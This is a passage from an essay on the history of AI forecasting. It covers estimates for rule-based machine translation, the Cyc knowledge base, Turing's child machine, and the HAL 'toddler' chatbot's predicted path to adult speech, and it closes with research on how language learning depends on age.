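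Dostert also estimated the total number of rules needed. According to Hutchins, Dostert told journalists that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words "for free translation", though nobody knows how confident he was. *Electronic Translation* gives an estimate of as many as 100 rules for scientific and technical literature in general.

The demonstration had needed six rules for 250 entries, or one for every 42, while Dostert's estimate allowed one for every 200 words. He assumed the vocabulary could grow 80-fold while the rules grew only 17-fold. If both had grown at the same pace, he would have needed 480 rules.

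One argument for the lower figure was that most new words might need only the existing rules, since Dostert and Garvin had chosen the six that affected translation more broadly than any others they had studied. But for the same reason, each later rule would affect translation less broadly than the first six, and Dostert had tested the rules only on sentences he had chosen himself. He needed to try them on ordinary Russian and see how often they failed.

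If Dostert was right that 100 rules would be enough, his date was reasonable. The first six had taken about a year, so at that speed the other 94 would have taken nearly 16 years. A team three times as productive could have finished in about five, and Dostert could expect to hire one. His forecast therefore depended on the figure of 100. It might have worried him that the programmers had needed two and a half times as many instructions to handle the demonstration's small part of two languages as to simulate the flight of a guided missile.

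### What happened to the hundred rules

The Georgetown project continued on a very small scale until June 1956, when it won a large grant that paid for more than twenty researchers. Hutchins writes that they studied the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned it. *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957) reports instead that several researchers were still extending the 1954 technique while others tried different ones. On either account, most of the team was starting afresh, and the six finished rules contributed little to their total.

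The total amount of work was also larger than it had looked. An analysis of Russian noun and verb endings alone had produced a program of some 500 statements, which shows how much Garvin had avoided by storing verbs whole. The 500 statements can't be compared directly with Dostert's 100 rules, because each rule took several statements to carry out. The researchers were still working only on organic chemistry. Russian has no word for "the", and their rules for when to insert it in English were right about 80% of the time on the text they tested.

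By 1957 the "perhaps three years" had passed, and Dostert wrote that researchers were "still barely past the threshold of our investigation". The five years ended in January 1959. He could fairly have complained about the lack of money before 1956, but he had not made the forecast conditional on it. Counting the five years from the 1956 grant would move the deadline to 1961.

In 1963 Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, installed a Georgetown system. On a generous reading, this fulfilled Dostert's prediction of machine translation in an important functional area, four years after the later of his two dates. But the system covered one pair of languages instead of the several he had predicted, and people had to correct its output.

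### A toy box in a pen

By then the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, another pioneer of machine translation, had argued that no amount of rule-writing would be enough. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given him the first research post in the field, to survey its prospects. He organised the 1952 conference that turned Dostert from a sceptic into an enthusiast. In 1960 Bar-Hillel published a survey claiming that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible.

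Bar-Hillel's example was a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Grammar alone doesn't settle which meaning is right, and Bar-Hillel argued that no program anyone could then imagine would choose correctly.

Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the computer an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. A person who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever. If he was right, the amount of work left, T, is infinite, and a forecaster cannot get a date by dividing it by a rate of progress.

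The example of the chairs doesn't quite prove this. Bar-Hillel himself pointed out that people don't keep all those facts in memory but work them out from the few they do keep. A computer that could do the same would need only a finite stock of facts. He replied that nobody had outlined a serious scheme for making a computer draw such conclusions. That was true in 1960, and it is a good reason to think nobody could then estimate the work, but a much weaker reason to think the work was impossible. Language models now translate sentences like his, although nobody wrote the encyclopaedia for them.

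Most researchers did not accept his conclusion until 1966. The American agencies funding the research had set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported that year that existing systems were inadequate and uneconomic, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of ...". The report virtually ended large-scale funding in the United States.

ALPAC complained that people had to edit the output of the newer Georgetown systems heavily, although the sentences from the 1954 program had needed no correction. Hutchins objects that this comparison is unfair, because the 1954 team built its program around a small set of sentences to attract attention and money, while the later systems had to translate real texts. He is right, but his objection also counts against Dostert's forecast, because such artificial sentences could not show how much work remained.

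Garvin defended the early work in 1967, writing that his rules had dealt with the two real decisions in any translation, which word to choose and where to put it. Hutchins adds that until 1954 machine translation had existed only in theory, on paper and in punched-card simulations, and that getting a computer of that period to do anything like it was remarkable. Dostert's plan to begin with narrow technical fields was also sound. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French. It did well because the bulletins use a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence. But Dostert was wrong about how soon such systems would arrive and how easily they would spread to other kinds of text.

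### Cyc and the plan to enter common sense by hand

In 1984 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat set out to write the encyclopaedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and began it at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff entered facts in a language of formal logic, mainly facts that printed encyclopaedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, or that people stop buying things when they die. Cyc could also draw conclusions from its facts, so staff who had entered "fewer than nine chairs" did not also have to enter "fewer than ten chairs".

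Lenat thought that the more a program knows, the more easily it learns, since new information usually connects with something already known. He therefore planned for people to type in facts only until Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text. After that, it would learn mostly by reading, and people would answer its questions. This plan meant he had to forecast when Cyc would start learning mostly by reading.

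The original plan called for about ten years of work, ending in the mid-1990s. In 1990 Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha published a midterm report arguing that the project might be finished in another five years, around 1995. The expected end date had moved by about one year over six years, a revision rate of less than 0.2.

Meanwhile the estimated total had risen sharply. A popular book of 1986 gave Lenat's estimate as 250,000 rules. In 1990 he and his colleagues were writing about a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, which are statements that the program takes as true. The figure had grown about 400-fold in four years, though a rule and an axiom may not be quite the same size. The forecast date could stay almost the same only because Lenat expected Cyc to collect most of the 100 million axioms by reading.

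In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had about a million axioms, after about a hundred person-years of work. At that rate, about 10,000 axioms per person-year, entering the other 99 million by hand would have taken a staff of a hundred another 99 years. The forecast depended almost entirely on how many axioms Cyc needed before it could read well enough to add the rest itself. Nobody had a way of estimating that, since no program had ever read that well.

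Reading did not replace entering facts by hand in 1995. In 2005 Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues, most of them at Lenat's company Cycorp, wrote that two decades of entering facts had given Cyc enough common sense to begin helping to expand its own knowledge. They described early work on using web searches to help the people entering facts. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and assertions, largely written by hand, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work.

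Lenat defended the project until he died in 2023. That year, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models make things up and cannot give sound reasons for their answers, and that a system like Cyc, which can list each step of its reasoning, could help correct them. They may be right, but this is a different purpose from the one Lenat gave in the 1980s, when he expected hand-written knowledge to make it possible for machines to read, and language models have since learned to use language fluently without it.

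### Why the totals grew

Dostert and Lenat had good records of their past work, but both badly underestimated the work left to do. This was partly because forecasters can count only the problems they have noticed, and some problems appear only when a program is tried on ordinary language. Dostert had used six rules for his whole dictionary. In the mid-1950s a Soviet group in Moscow built an English-Russian system with 952 English words, and its instructions for translating just "much" and "many" contained six checks, such as whether the word before was "how", "as" or "very".

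Rules also affect one another. In the 1954 program, the phrase "by optical measurement" came out correctly because the same rule took "by" from the ending of the Russian adjective and, finding a code there, printed nothing for the ending of the noun. Anyone who changed how the program treated adjectives would have had to check the nouns again. Six rules form only 15 pairs, but 100 rules form 4,950. Most pairs never interact, but the programmers have to find out which ones do, so each new rule tends to take longer to add than the one before. Then v falls while T rises, and a forecast based on their early values underestimates the time needed.

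A forecaster could have checked for this by taking ordinary text that nobody had chosen for the program, working through it sentence by sentence, and recording how many new rules each sentence required. If the number fell steadily towards zero, she could extend the curve and estimate the total, but if it levelled off above zero, the total had no visible end. A. F. R. Brown, a Georgetown researcher, worked in a way that would have suited such a count. He wrote procedures to translate one sentence of a French chemistry text, tried them on another, added what was missing and went on to the next. Dostert made his estimate of 100 rules before this work and based it on sentences that the existing rules already fitted.

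Even a good curve would hold only for that kind of text. A curve based on sentences about chemistry can't predict how many rules a conversation about a family quarrel will need. The check was harder still for Cyc, because understanding a paragraph can depend on facts that appear nowhere in it, such as the size of a writing pen in Bar-Hillel's story.

### What Turing got right

Turing's estimate of the total work was never revised upward, because nobody tried to write the billion binary digits of program it covered. He correctly expected programming to hold machines back longer than memory size would. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000, but nobody that year knew how to program any computer to play his imitation game well.

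Turing's memory estimate looks low compared with the machines that eventually succeeded. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the three-player test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion binary digits, roughly 6,500 times his figure. This doesn't prove him wrong, because nobody has shown that LLaMa needs all of those numbers, and a smaller program might do as well. The model's size falls within the range of estimates of the brain's memory that he started from, but well above the low end that he preferred.

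He was wrong about speed, at least for machines of this kind. LLaMa does roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or piece of a word. The Manchester computer did about a thousand operations a second, so it would have needed about 25 years to produce each word or piece.

Turing's best judgement was to look for a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. He calculated that this would take sixty people fifty years, wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed to build a simple program and teach it like a child. Dostert and Lenat, by contrast, made their estimates and then hired people to write the rules. Engineers wrote almost none of LLaMa's 6.5 trillion digits, because the training process set them automatically. Turing's sixty workers, at a thousand digits a day each, would have needed about 300,000 years to write that many.

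## Forecasting an adult speaker from a machine that talked like a toddler

The faster method that Turing proposed in 1950 was to build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it. In 2001 an Israeli company announced that it had begun to do this. Its program, HAL, conversed by typed text at what the company called the level of an 18-month-old, and the company expected it to talk like an adult about ten years later. Children progress from toddler speech to adult speech on a well-known schedule, and the forecast depended on the program doing the same.

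### Turing's child machine

Turing reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experiences. Programmers who try to write an adult mind directly have to supply the results of all three by hand. If they write a newborn's mind instead, a teacher can supply much of the rest.

Turing hoped the newborn's mind would be a small program. He compared it to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He didn't expect the first attempt to work, so an experimenter would have to build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

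This assumption implies that once somebody has a machine that learns as well as a child, it should take 15 or 20 years to bring up. Turing could not turn this forecast into a calendar date because he didn't know how many child machines the experimenter would have to try first.

Turing meant the teacher to use rewards and punishments, but he saw that these carry very little information. A pupil who had to learn a poem by guessing each word and hearing "no" would need an enormous number of guesses. So the teacher also needed a way to tell the machine things. He taught a few things to a simple machine of his own, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

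### How HAL learned

Jack Dunietz, a software entrepreneur, founded the company, Artificial Intelligence NV (Ai), near Tel Aviv at the beginning of 2000. The neurolinguist Anat Treister-Goren ran its training department. Its chief scientist was Jason Hutchens, an Australian who had won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, in 1996. In *Creating AI*, Treister-Goren and Hutchens wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had seriously pursued Turing's suggestion before. They rejected hand-written grammar and followed the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought people learn to speak as they learn anything else, from examples and the consequences of their actions.

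HAL began with no words and no grammar. It received only typed characters and its trainer's rewards and punishments. It had two statistical models. The first estimated which symbol was likely to come next, given the symbols so far. A program can write text with such a model alone by repeatedly choosing a likely next symbol, but the text will have little to do with what the other person has just said. The second model therefore tracked which of HAL's outputs had earned rewards. HAL's replies were a compromise between the two, made of symbols that were likely to come next and likely to be rewarded.

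HAL also combined characters into larger units. If "b" and "a" often occurred together, it could join them into a chunk, "ba", and treat that as a single new symbol. It could also join chunks to each other, and so it formed whole words, although it had been given no information about words. Treister-Goren and Hutchens report that it could learn half a dozen words from a single page of dialogue.

A second process grouped symbols into classes. If HAL had put, say, "ball" and "dolly" in the same class, it could apply what it had learned about "ball" to "dolly", even if it had seen "dolly" only once or twice. Each class had exactly two members, but one class could be a member of another, so large groups formed quickly. Some of the new chunks and classes turned out to be mistakes, but HAL could easily split them again because each had just two parts.

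The trainer corrected a reply by backspacing over the part she didn't like and typing what HAL should have written. HAL treated the characters she kept as rewarded, the place where she began deleting as punished, and her additions as an example to follow. This largely solved Turing's problem with the poem, because each correction included the right answer.

Treister-Goren and Hutchens said they could not disclose the details of their learning algorithms, so other researchers could not rebuild HAL and teach it themselves. They had to rely on what the company published about HAL's conversations.

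### Fifteen months, then eighteen

The company described HAL's progress by developmental age, the age at which children typically use language like HAL's. This measure came from speech therapy, which compares a patient's language with what is normal at each age. Therapists measure features such as vocabulary size and the mean length of an utterance, both of which grow as children get older.

For the first milestone, a psycholinguist from outside the company read an unedited transcript of a conversation between HAL and its trainer. She concluded that HAL was conversing like a 15-month-old. It had a productive vocabulary of about ten words: "mommy", "daddy", "ball", "block", "bunny", "birdy", "juice", "dolly", "hal" and "byebye". Its utterances had a mean length of 1.5.

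She also credited HAL with understanding about 60 words, on much weaker grounds. The trainer used at least 60 different words in the conversation, and HAL's replies were relevant. Relevant replies don't show that HAL understood each word. When the trainer asked it to give the bunny the ball, HAL typed "bunny". A child could have shown that she understood the sentence by handing over the ball, but HAL only repeated a word from it.

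It is also unclear when the judge learned that HAL was a program. Treister-Goren and Hutchens call her "unsuspecting", but also say that she had been "made aware that HAL is a computer program" and still explained its errors as if it had a body. She may have learned this after giving her verdict or before writing her report. If she knew beforehand, HAL didn't fool her. Even if she didn't, the test was easy, because she had no child's transcript to compare with HAL's and couldn't question HAL herself.

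When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it answered "block". In one of her more generous explanations, the psycholinguist put this down to the similar sounds of the two words, which a small child might confuse. But HAL had been given only letters, and "block" was one of its ten words, so its mistake can't have had the same cause as a child's.

The company was less careful in its publicity than in its paper. In March 2001 a science correspondent sent some of the publicity to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and asked for his opinion. The text, quoted in Harnad (2001), *Re: Turing Test question*, announced that HAL had passed an "Infant Turing Test", in which a user could not tell whether he was dealing with a human or a computer. The judge described in the company's paper was a reader, not a user. Newspapers later reported that several experts had been fooled.

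There is even less evidence for the 18-month level. *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, an August 2001 Reuters story that Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list, reports that HAL could produce 50 words and understand about 200. *Computer babbles like a baby*, a BBC News report by Chen (2001), adds that a language expert had examined transcripts and found everything one would expect at 18 months. Treister-Goren and Hutchens print only an extract from one conversation.

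In that extract, the trainer asks where daddy is and HAL answers "daddy gone". They plan a trip to the park, and HAL says "ball now park mommy". Asked what food to take, HAL first gives a muddled reply about a banana story and night, then says "bananas". When the trainer agrees, HAL adds "monkeys eat bananas". This is the most impressive line, because HAL had picked it up on another day, in a conversation about a zoo, and brought it back when it was relevant.

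However, the trainer supplies much of the meaning in these exchanges. When HAL says "take car bye bye", she replies that they will take the car because the park is far, which makes it seem that the two have discussed it. Parents do this with real toddlers too. Treister-Goren and Hutchens acknowledge that their reading of the line may seem far-fetched, but argue that people interpret one another in the same way. Interpreting HAL generously is a fair way to teach it, but it makes the transcript poor evidence of what HAL understood. Treister-Goren also told the BBC that she was attached to HAL and had found it increasingly hard to call it "it".

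### The dates of 2001

The company and its staff gave several dates for HAL's later development within about six months:

| Date of report | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2001 | HAL's makers | A five-year-old's conversation "in the near future" |
| April 2001 | The company; the individual speaker is unclear | A three-year-old's speech by the end of 2003 and an adult's by 2005 |
| August 2001 | Hutchens | About a decade from a toddler's language to an adult's |
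| August 2001 | The company | A program that passes the Turing test within ten years |
| September 2001 | Dunietz | Computers that converse naturally within ten years, and are part of daily life by 2010 |

The first comes from Techdirt's *Hal Lives! But Talks Like A Baby* (2001), which also reports that HAL's makers admitted it was not intelligent. The August forecasts come from the Reuters story and the September one from Chen.

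Between April and August, the forecast date for adult speech moved from 2005 to about 2011. If the same people had given both dates for the same event, their forecast would have slipped six years in four months, a rate of 18 years per year, and it would mean they had lost much of their confidence.

The forecasts more likely differed because different people made them. Ten years seems to have been the company's general plan, since Treister-Goren and Hutchens call the work a "decade-long research project", and a decade from the founding in 2000 gives Dunietz's date of 2010. If so, April's date of 2005 was one person's optimism or a reporter's misunderstanding, and nobody revised it. It is also unclear who made the ten-year forecast. Conspiracy_Of_Doves, in *Israeli AI System "Hal" And The Turing Test*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, credits it to Treister-Goren, while Reuters credits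 it to Hutchens. Both may have said it, or one of the reports may be wrong.

April's timetable is also oddly uneven. HAL would take more than two and a half years to get from the level of an 18-month-old to that of a three-year-old, which is slower than a child. It would then reach an adult's level in two more years at most, at least seven times as fast as a child. Whoever drew up the timetable must have expected HAL to learn much faster once it had some language. Lenat had expected the same of Cyc, and by 2001 the speed-up was several years overdue.

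None of the forecasts included a probability, and the company published no calculation behind them. Hutchens told Reuters that existing computers were already powerful enough for artificial intelligence, but "It's just that we don't know the secret yet." He could have had good reasons to be confident that somebody would find the secret, but not to say when. The company was evidently still looking for better ways for programs to learn. That same August, according to Kurzweil Library's *Challenge to create program that can win a game without knowing rules* (2001), it offered a $2,000 prize for a program that could learn to win an unfamiliar game, with a workshop in Israel for the three best teams.

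### Two points on a growth curve

HAL used about 10 words at the 15-month level and about 50 at the 18-month level. We can extrapolate from these two measurements to estimate how long it would need to reach an adult's vocabulary. I assume a round figure of 40,000 words for an adult, though estimates vary a good deal.

One answer assumes that it keeps adding 40 words every three months:

(40,000 - 50) / 40 ≈ 999 steps of three months ≈ 250 years

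But the vocabulary also grew fivefold between the two levels. If it keeps multiplying by five, the number of steps n satisfies

50 × 5ⁿ = 40,000, so n = log 800 / log 5 ≈ 4.2 steps ≈ 1 year.

The same two measurements give a forecast of 250 years if growth is linear and one year if it is exponential. Real children fall between the two. A child who reaches 40,000 words at about seventeen and a half takes 16 years to get there from the 50-word stage, adding an average of some 620 words every three months. If children kept multiplying their vocabulary by five every three months, they would have 1,250 words at age two, which a few do, and more than 30,000 at two and a half.

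Since people recognise many more words than they use, and estimates of adult vocabulary usually count the words they recognise, it may be fairer to start from the words HAL was said to understand. These rose from about 60 to about 200:

| Assumption about growth | From words used (10, then 50) | From words understood (60, then 200) |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of new words every three months | 250 years | 71 years |
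| The same multiplication every three months | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| A child's own pace | 16 years | 16 years |

All of these figures are years of developmental age. The 250 years mean that HAL would have an adult's vocabulary when it talked like a child of about 251, which is meaningless, not that the company would have needed until 2251. Converting developmental age to a calendar date requires knowing how long the staff took to move HAL from 15 months to 18, and they never published the dates of the two evaluations.

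Publicity gives a rough idea of HAL's rate of progress. According to Chen, HAL was "born" just over a year before September 2001, or around the summer of 2000. By late March 2001 the company was claiming the level of an 18-month-old. HAL had gained 18 months of developmental age in about nine months, twice a child's speed. At that speed it would cover the remaining 16 or so years in eight, and talk like an adult in 2009. Measured to September 2001, when the claimed level was still 18 months, the speed is lower and the date is about 2013. Both estimates give roughly a decade. Nobody at the company is known to have done this calculation, but it may be why ten years sounded reasonable to them.

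The calculation treats each month of developmental age as equally hard to achieve, and the company's own publicity already gave some reason to doubt this. The company gave HAL's age as 18 months in March, August and September. HAL may have improved in between without a new evaluation, but the public record shows no gain in half a year, during which a real toddler would have gone from single words and word pairs to short sentences.

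Vocabulary is also the easiest part of language to give a computer. Any spelling checker of 2001 had a list of 40,000 words. If HAL could learn six words from a page of dialogue, it would have needed fewer than 7,000 pages to learn them all, and a trainer typing ten pages each working day could have finished in under three years. An adult can also follow a story, notice a misunderstanding and explain something twice in different ways. HAL's two vocabulary counts give no indication of how soon it could do any of that.

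### From a toddler's words to a toddler's learning

A parent who hears fifty words from an 18-month-old can be fairly confident that the child will one day talk like an adult, because nearly all children learn to, and the fifty words show only that this one is on schedule. Nobody had ever seen a program like HAL progress from toddler speech to adult speech, so its fifty words could not justify the same confidence.

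There are much easier ways to produce fifty words than to learn as a child does. A programmer could write a few hundred stock replies containing "mommy", "juice" and "bye bye", and a sympathetic trainer would make some of them fit. That program would have a developmental age of perhaps 18 months, and its language would never develop further. HAL was better because it picked up its words from conversation. But the fact that a method can learn fifty words doesn't show that it can learn to tell a story.

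Toddler talk is also unusually easy to imitate, because listeners expect it to be broken. Den Beste's *Has the Turing test fallen?* (1 March 2001) started a discussion of HAL on the website MetaFilter. One participant said that the programs that came closest to passing the Turing test did so by imitating babies or psychotics. PARRY, one of the best-known early chat programs, did play a paranoid patient. Eugene Goostman's 13-year-old persona later worked in the same way.

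Treister-Goren and Hutchens themselves describe a further problem with developmental age. A program may produce long, complex sentences typical of a child of five or older while using pronouns like a nine-month-old. In children, these abilities grow more or less together, so one age describes a child quite well. In a program, they can be at different levels, so its "age" depends on which ability the judge notices.

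Chen reports that the company's computer experts also adjusted HAL's algorithms every few months to improve its performance. Treister-Goren and Hutchens say the trainers took the second version of HAL as far as they could by training alone, so further progress depended on what the researchers invented next. Redesigning HAL was in keeping with Turing's plan, in which the experimenter keeps replacing one child machine with a better one. But it removes the reason for expecting HAL to keep to a child's schedule, because children learn to speak without being redesigned.

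To support their forecast, the makers could have kept the algorithms unchanged and measured how much teaching each new ability took. If HAL needed fewer corrections for its second fifty words than for its first, and then began to combine words that its trainer had never combined, they would have had some evidence that its earlier learning was helping it learn more. They could also have had a different trainer teach a second copy of HAL. Either test could have produced evidence against the forecast within a year, though passing both would not have proved that HAL could learn to speak like an adult.

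### What the critics asked for

Several people made versions of this objection at the time. In the MetaFilter discussion, a participant called argybarg complained that the distance from a 15-month-old to a 30-year-old is enormous, and that science reporters treat any small step as if the rest were a formality. Another, cCranium, replied that the rest was a formality, because although the work would be hard, passing as an infant proved that it could be done. HAL's result was much too weak to prove this. Den Beste himself expected a machine to pass the Turing test in about 50 years, which was too late by about as many years as April's forecast of 2005 was too early.

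Allsop (2001), in *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, proposed checking whether HAL could progress from the level of an 18-month-old to that of a four-year-old. He called the difference "fantastic" and wrote that if HAL crossed it, he would believe that the company really had something. The company should also know in a year or two, long before the ten years were up. This was good practical advice because most four-year-olds talk in full sentences about things that aren't in front of them, so a trainer can no longer make up for a few stray nouns by guessing what they mean.

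Allsop was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Re: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, Yudkowsky put the company's chance of passing the Turing test in ten years at zero unless it adopted a completely new theory. He guessed that HAL's babblings were as dumb as they looked and would not scale up, but admitted he was working from a few fragments of technical description. The outcome fits his forecast, although zero was a rash probability to give on so little evidence.

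Harnad had two objections. First, he said, there is no infant Turing test, just as there is no worm or monkey test. There is only the full test, in which a machine must be able to do everything a person can do, indistinguishably from a person and for a lifetime if necessary. This standard is much stricter than most versions of the test, but one can accept his point about infants without accepting the standard, because an 18-month-old can't answer most of the questions an interrogator might ask.

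Harnad's second objection was that a computer program alone handles words only as symbols. He argued that for words to mean anything to it, it has to connect them with things it can see and handle, so HAL would need to be a robot with senses and limbs. He also joked that 18-month-olds aren't much good at writing letters anyway. This is a fair point about the evaluation, because no real toddler could hold a typed conversation as HAL did.

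The second objection has not held up well as a prediction about conversation, though. GPT-5 and LLaMa have no bodies, and interrogators could not pick them out in 15-minute games. Harnad could reply that 15 minutes is much shorter than a lifetime, and that a computer that passed would, in his view, reveal a flaw in the test and still have no mind. But HAL's makers were forecasting how a machine would talk, and a machine could learn to talk convincingly without a body.

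### The case for starting with a child

Harnad also defended the project. A finished machine might start work as an adult, he wrote, but nobody will get near one that passes the full test without first building models of simpler creatures. He found HAL interesting as one of these early "toy" models.

The developmental approach also had practical advantages. Dostert and Lenat could report how many rules they had written, but not how close their programs were to understanding language. HAL's makers had a published scale of what children do at each age, and their trainers could tell the programmers which skill was missing. The scale also let outsiders check the forecast before the adult date. The April timetable had HAL talking like a three-year-old by the end of 2003, but as far as the public record shows, HAL did not reach that level by then.

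Language models also use HAL's basic ingredients. They predict the next symbol, using word pieces that resemble HAL's chunks, and developers then adjust their behaviour with human judgements of their replies. Hutchens was right to expect more from these methods than from hand-written grammar. But HAL's makers got the order of training wrong. Language models learned first from huge collections of writing, most of it by adults, and then from human judgements, rather than starting with a patient trainer who taught them to say "ball" and then "ball now park mommy".

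### What became of HAL

Hutchens left the company in 2001. No second evaluation by a named outside expert seems to have been published since, nor any developmental age above 18 months. *Ai Research* (2004), a copy of the company's description of itself posted on a blog in June 2004, says the staff were raising the child machine in one of the largest mansions in Israel and making sure that it would pass the Turing test "within the next 10 years".

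If the company wrote this in 2004, its forecast had moved from 2011 to 2014 in three years, a revision rate of 1. But it may well have written the text in 2001 and left it up. When a web page promises something within ten years but has no date, the deadline moves a day later each day.

Dunietz described the project himself in the Israeli magazine *Galileo* in June 2010. An English version, *What does the computer say?*, spells his name Donitz. By then the company had built five generations of its virtual speakers, and tens of thousands of people had talked with them on its website. Some users had spent hundreds of hours teaching their own speaker, and the most advanced speakers stored hundreds of thousands of sentences.

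In his example of how they learned, a trainer tells HAL "My name is Reuven", and HAL gives the wrong reply. The trainer types "wrong", followed by the correct reply, "Hello Reuven. Nice to meet you." After a second correction with the name Shimon, HAL can greet Yaki, a name it has not seen before. The program has learned to answer sentences of the form "my name is X" with "hello X". This is generalisation from two examples, but it is a long way from adult conversation, and a programmer could have written the rule quickly.

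The company's website also had a second speaker, ALAN, which tried to talk like an adult but was not a later version of HAL. According to one of ALAN's replies in the article, HAL still talked like a baby but had the more advanced technology and would probably be wiser one day. Ten years after the company's founding, HAL still talked like a child.

Dunietz claimed that the first prototype had already met Turing's forecast in 2000, because quite a few users had chatted with it for five minutes or more without suspecting a machine. This doesn't count, because those users were not trying to tell a machine from a person, and nobody recorded how many users did suspect one. He conceded that fooling unsuspecting people for a few minutes was only the beginning. He now expected intelligent computers "within a few years, during our lifetime". He planned a new venture, International Language Machines,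 to put the conversational programs on smartphones, where their "virtual age" would rise with each version, but this time he gave no year for them to reach adulthood.

If the predicted event is text conversation that ordinary people can't tell from a person's, the main forecast, taken as 2011, was 13 to 15 years too early, and the April date 19 to 21 years. Other machines, trained differently, did what HAL's makers had expected of HAL.

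### Other machine children

Kurzweil Library's *'We're building a brain!'* (2002) describes a rival to HAL called LAD (Language Acquisition Device), which the London company Lobal Technologies was building from neural networks modelled on five language areas of the brain. Like HAL, it had the language skills of a child of about 18 months. In April 2002 Lobal hoped to give it the language skills of a six-year-old, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a year. Times Higher Education reports that John Taylor, the King's College London mathematician behind the project, aimed to reach the same level by 2003.

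LAD would have had to advance four and a half developmental years in one calendar year, faster than even HAL's average under the April timetable. The target also shows how loosely developers used developmental age. A thousand words is closer to the spoken vocabulary of a three-year-old, and most six-year-olds know many times more. Lobal planned to use the technology in computer games. There is no sign that LAD ever reached the level of a six-year-old.

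Other projects also took child development as a model, but without the timetable. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000) describes a visit to the New York company Intelligenesis, whose staff compared their work on a program called WebMind to child-rearing. In 1993, Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn from bodily experience as an infant does. Cog had the eyes and arms that Harnad wanted for HAL, but its makers concentrated on seeing, reaching and social attention, and don't appear to have set a date for adult speech.

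In 2012, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire presented DeeChee, a robot they had built with a deliberately small goal. According to Scientific American's *AI Takes Baby Steps*, they wanted to reproduce the stage between six and 14 months, when babbling turns into first words, by having people talk with the robot face to face. They were studying how children might learn, and made no promise about when DeeChee would speak like an adult. Robots taught this way have generally not reached the level of a two-year-old, the age just before children start to speak fluently.

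The later forecast most like HAL's came from OpenCog, an open-source general intelligence project that Ben Goertzel started in 2008 after leading the work on WebMind. He and his colleagues proposed to teach their programs in a virtual preschool. In a roadmap from the early 2010s, they forecast full human-level general intelligence, not just speech, for around 2020. OpenCog did not meet that date.

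## How much language children, adults and machines need

HAL's makers expected a program that began like a child to end up talking like an adult. Research on second languages gives reason to doubt this reasoning even for people, because the fastest beginners often don't reach the highest level. Forecasters can also compare the total amount of language people and machines need, regardless of how fast they learn. A speech researcher did this in 2003, found an enormous gap, and concluded that more data alone was not a satisfactory way to close it. The gap was real, but it turned out to be a poor predictor of how soon machines would succeed.

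### Fast beginners

In 1978 Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle published a study of English speakers picking up Dutch after moving to the Netherlands. They tested each person three times during the first year, on skills such as pronunciation, grammar and translation. Teenagers aged 12 to 15 and adults progressed fastest in the first few months. By the end of the year, the children aged 8 to 10 and the teenagers had the best command of Dutch, while the 3- to 5-year-olds scored lowest on every test. Snow and Hoefnagel-Höhle took this as evidence against the critical period hypothesis, the idea that people can fully learn a language only before about puberty.

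Long (1990), in *Maturational Constraints on Language Development*, replied that studies of this length measure how fast people start learning a language, while the dispute was about how well they eventually learn it. He and two colleagues had reviewed the evidence in 1979 and found that adults got through the early stages of grammar faster than children, and older children faster than younger ones, but people who had started as children did better in the long run. Some of the studies that favoured adults were very short. In one, college students did better than children aged 8 to 12 after 25 minutes of Russian. Adults know how to take tests and can reason about a rule, which helps much more in a first lesson than after ten years.

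First languages provide a more extreme case. Genie spent most of her childhood in isolation and had no language when she was discovered at 13. According to Long, she went through the early stages faster than ordinary children do, but stopped well short of adult grammar and almost never used plurals. Isabelle grew up shut away with a mother who could not speak, and left captivity at six and a half. She also learned faster than ordinary children, and reached a normal level within 18 months. The cases of two badly mistreated children can't establish a general rule, but an observer could not have predicted from their early speed which of them would catch up.

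### Two-thirds of a million grammar tests

Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, collected enough data to study learning speed and final level together. They put a grammar quiz online that guessed each player's native language and dialect of English. People shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and 669,498 players gave usable answers. The researchers scored only the 95 questions on which most native speakers agreed in all 13 dialects they checked.

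They wanted to know how learning ability changes with age, and they explain why final levels of proficiency alone can't show it. If the ability collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, someone who started at five would finish just in time, but someone who started at seven would have only eight years before the collapse. Final levels would then be lower for everyone who started after five, even though a seven-year-old learns just as well as a five-year-old.

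To separate the two, the researchers fitted a model in which learning slows as less remains to be learned. While the learning rate is constant, it comes to

g = 1 - e^(-E × r × n)

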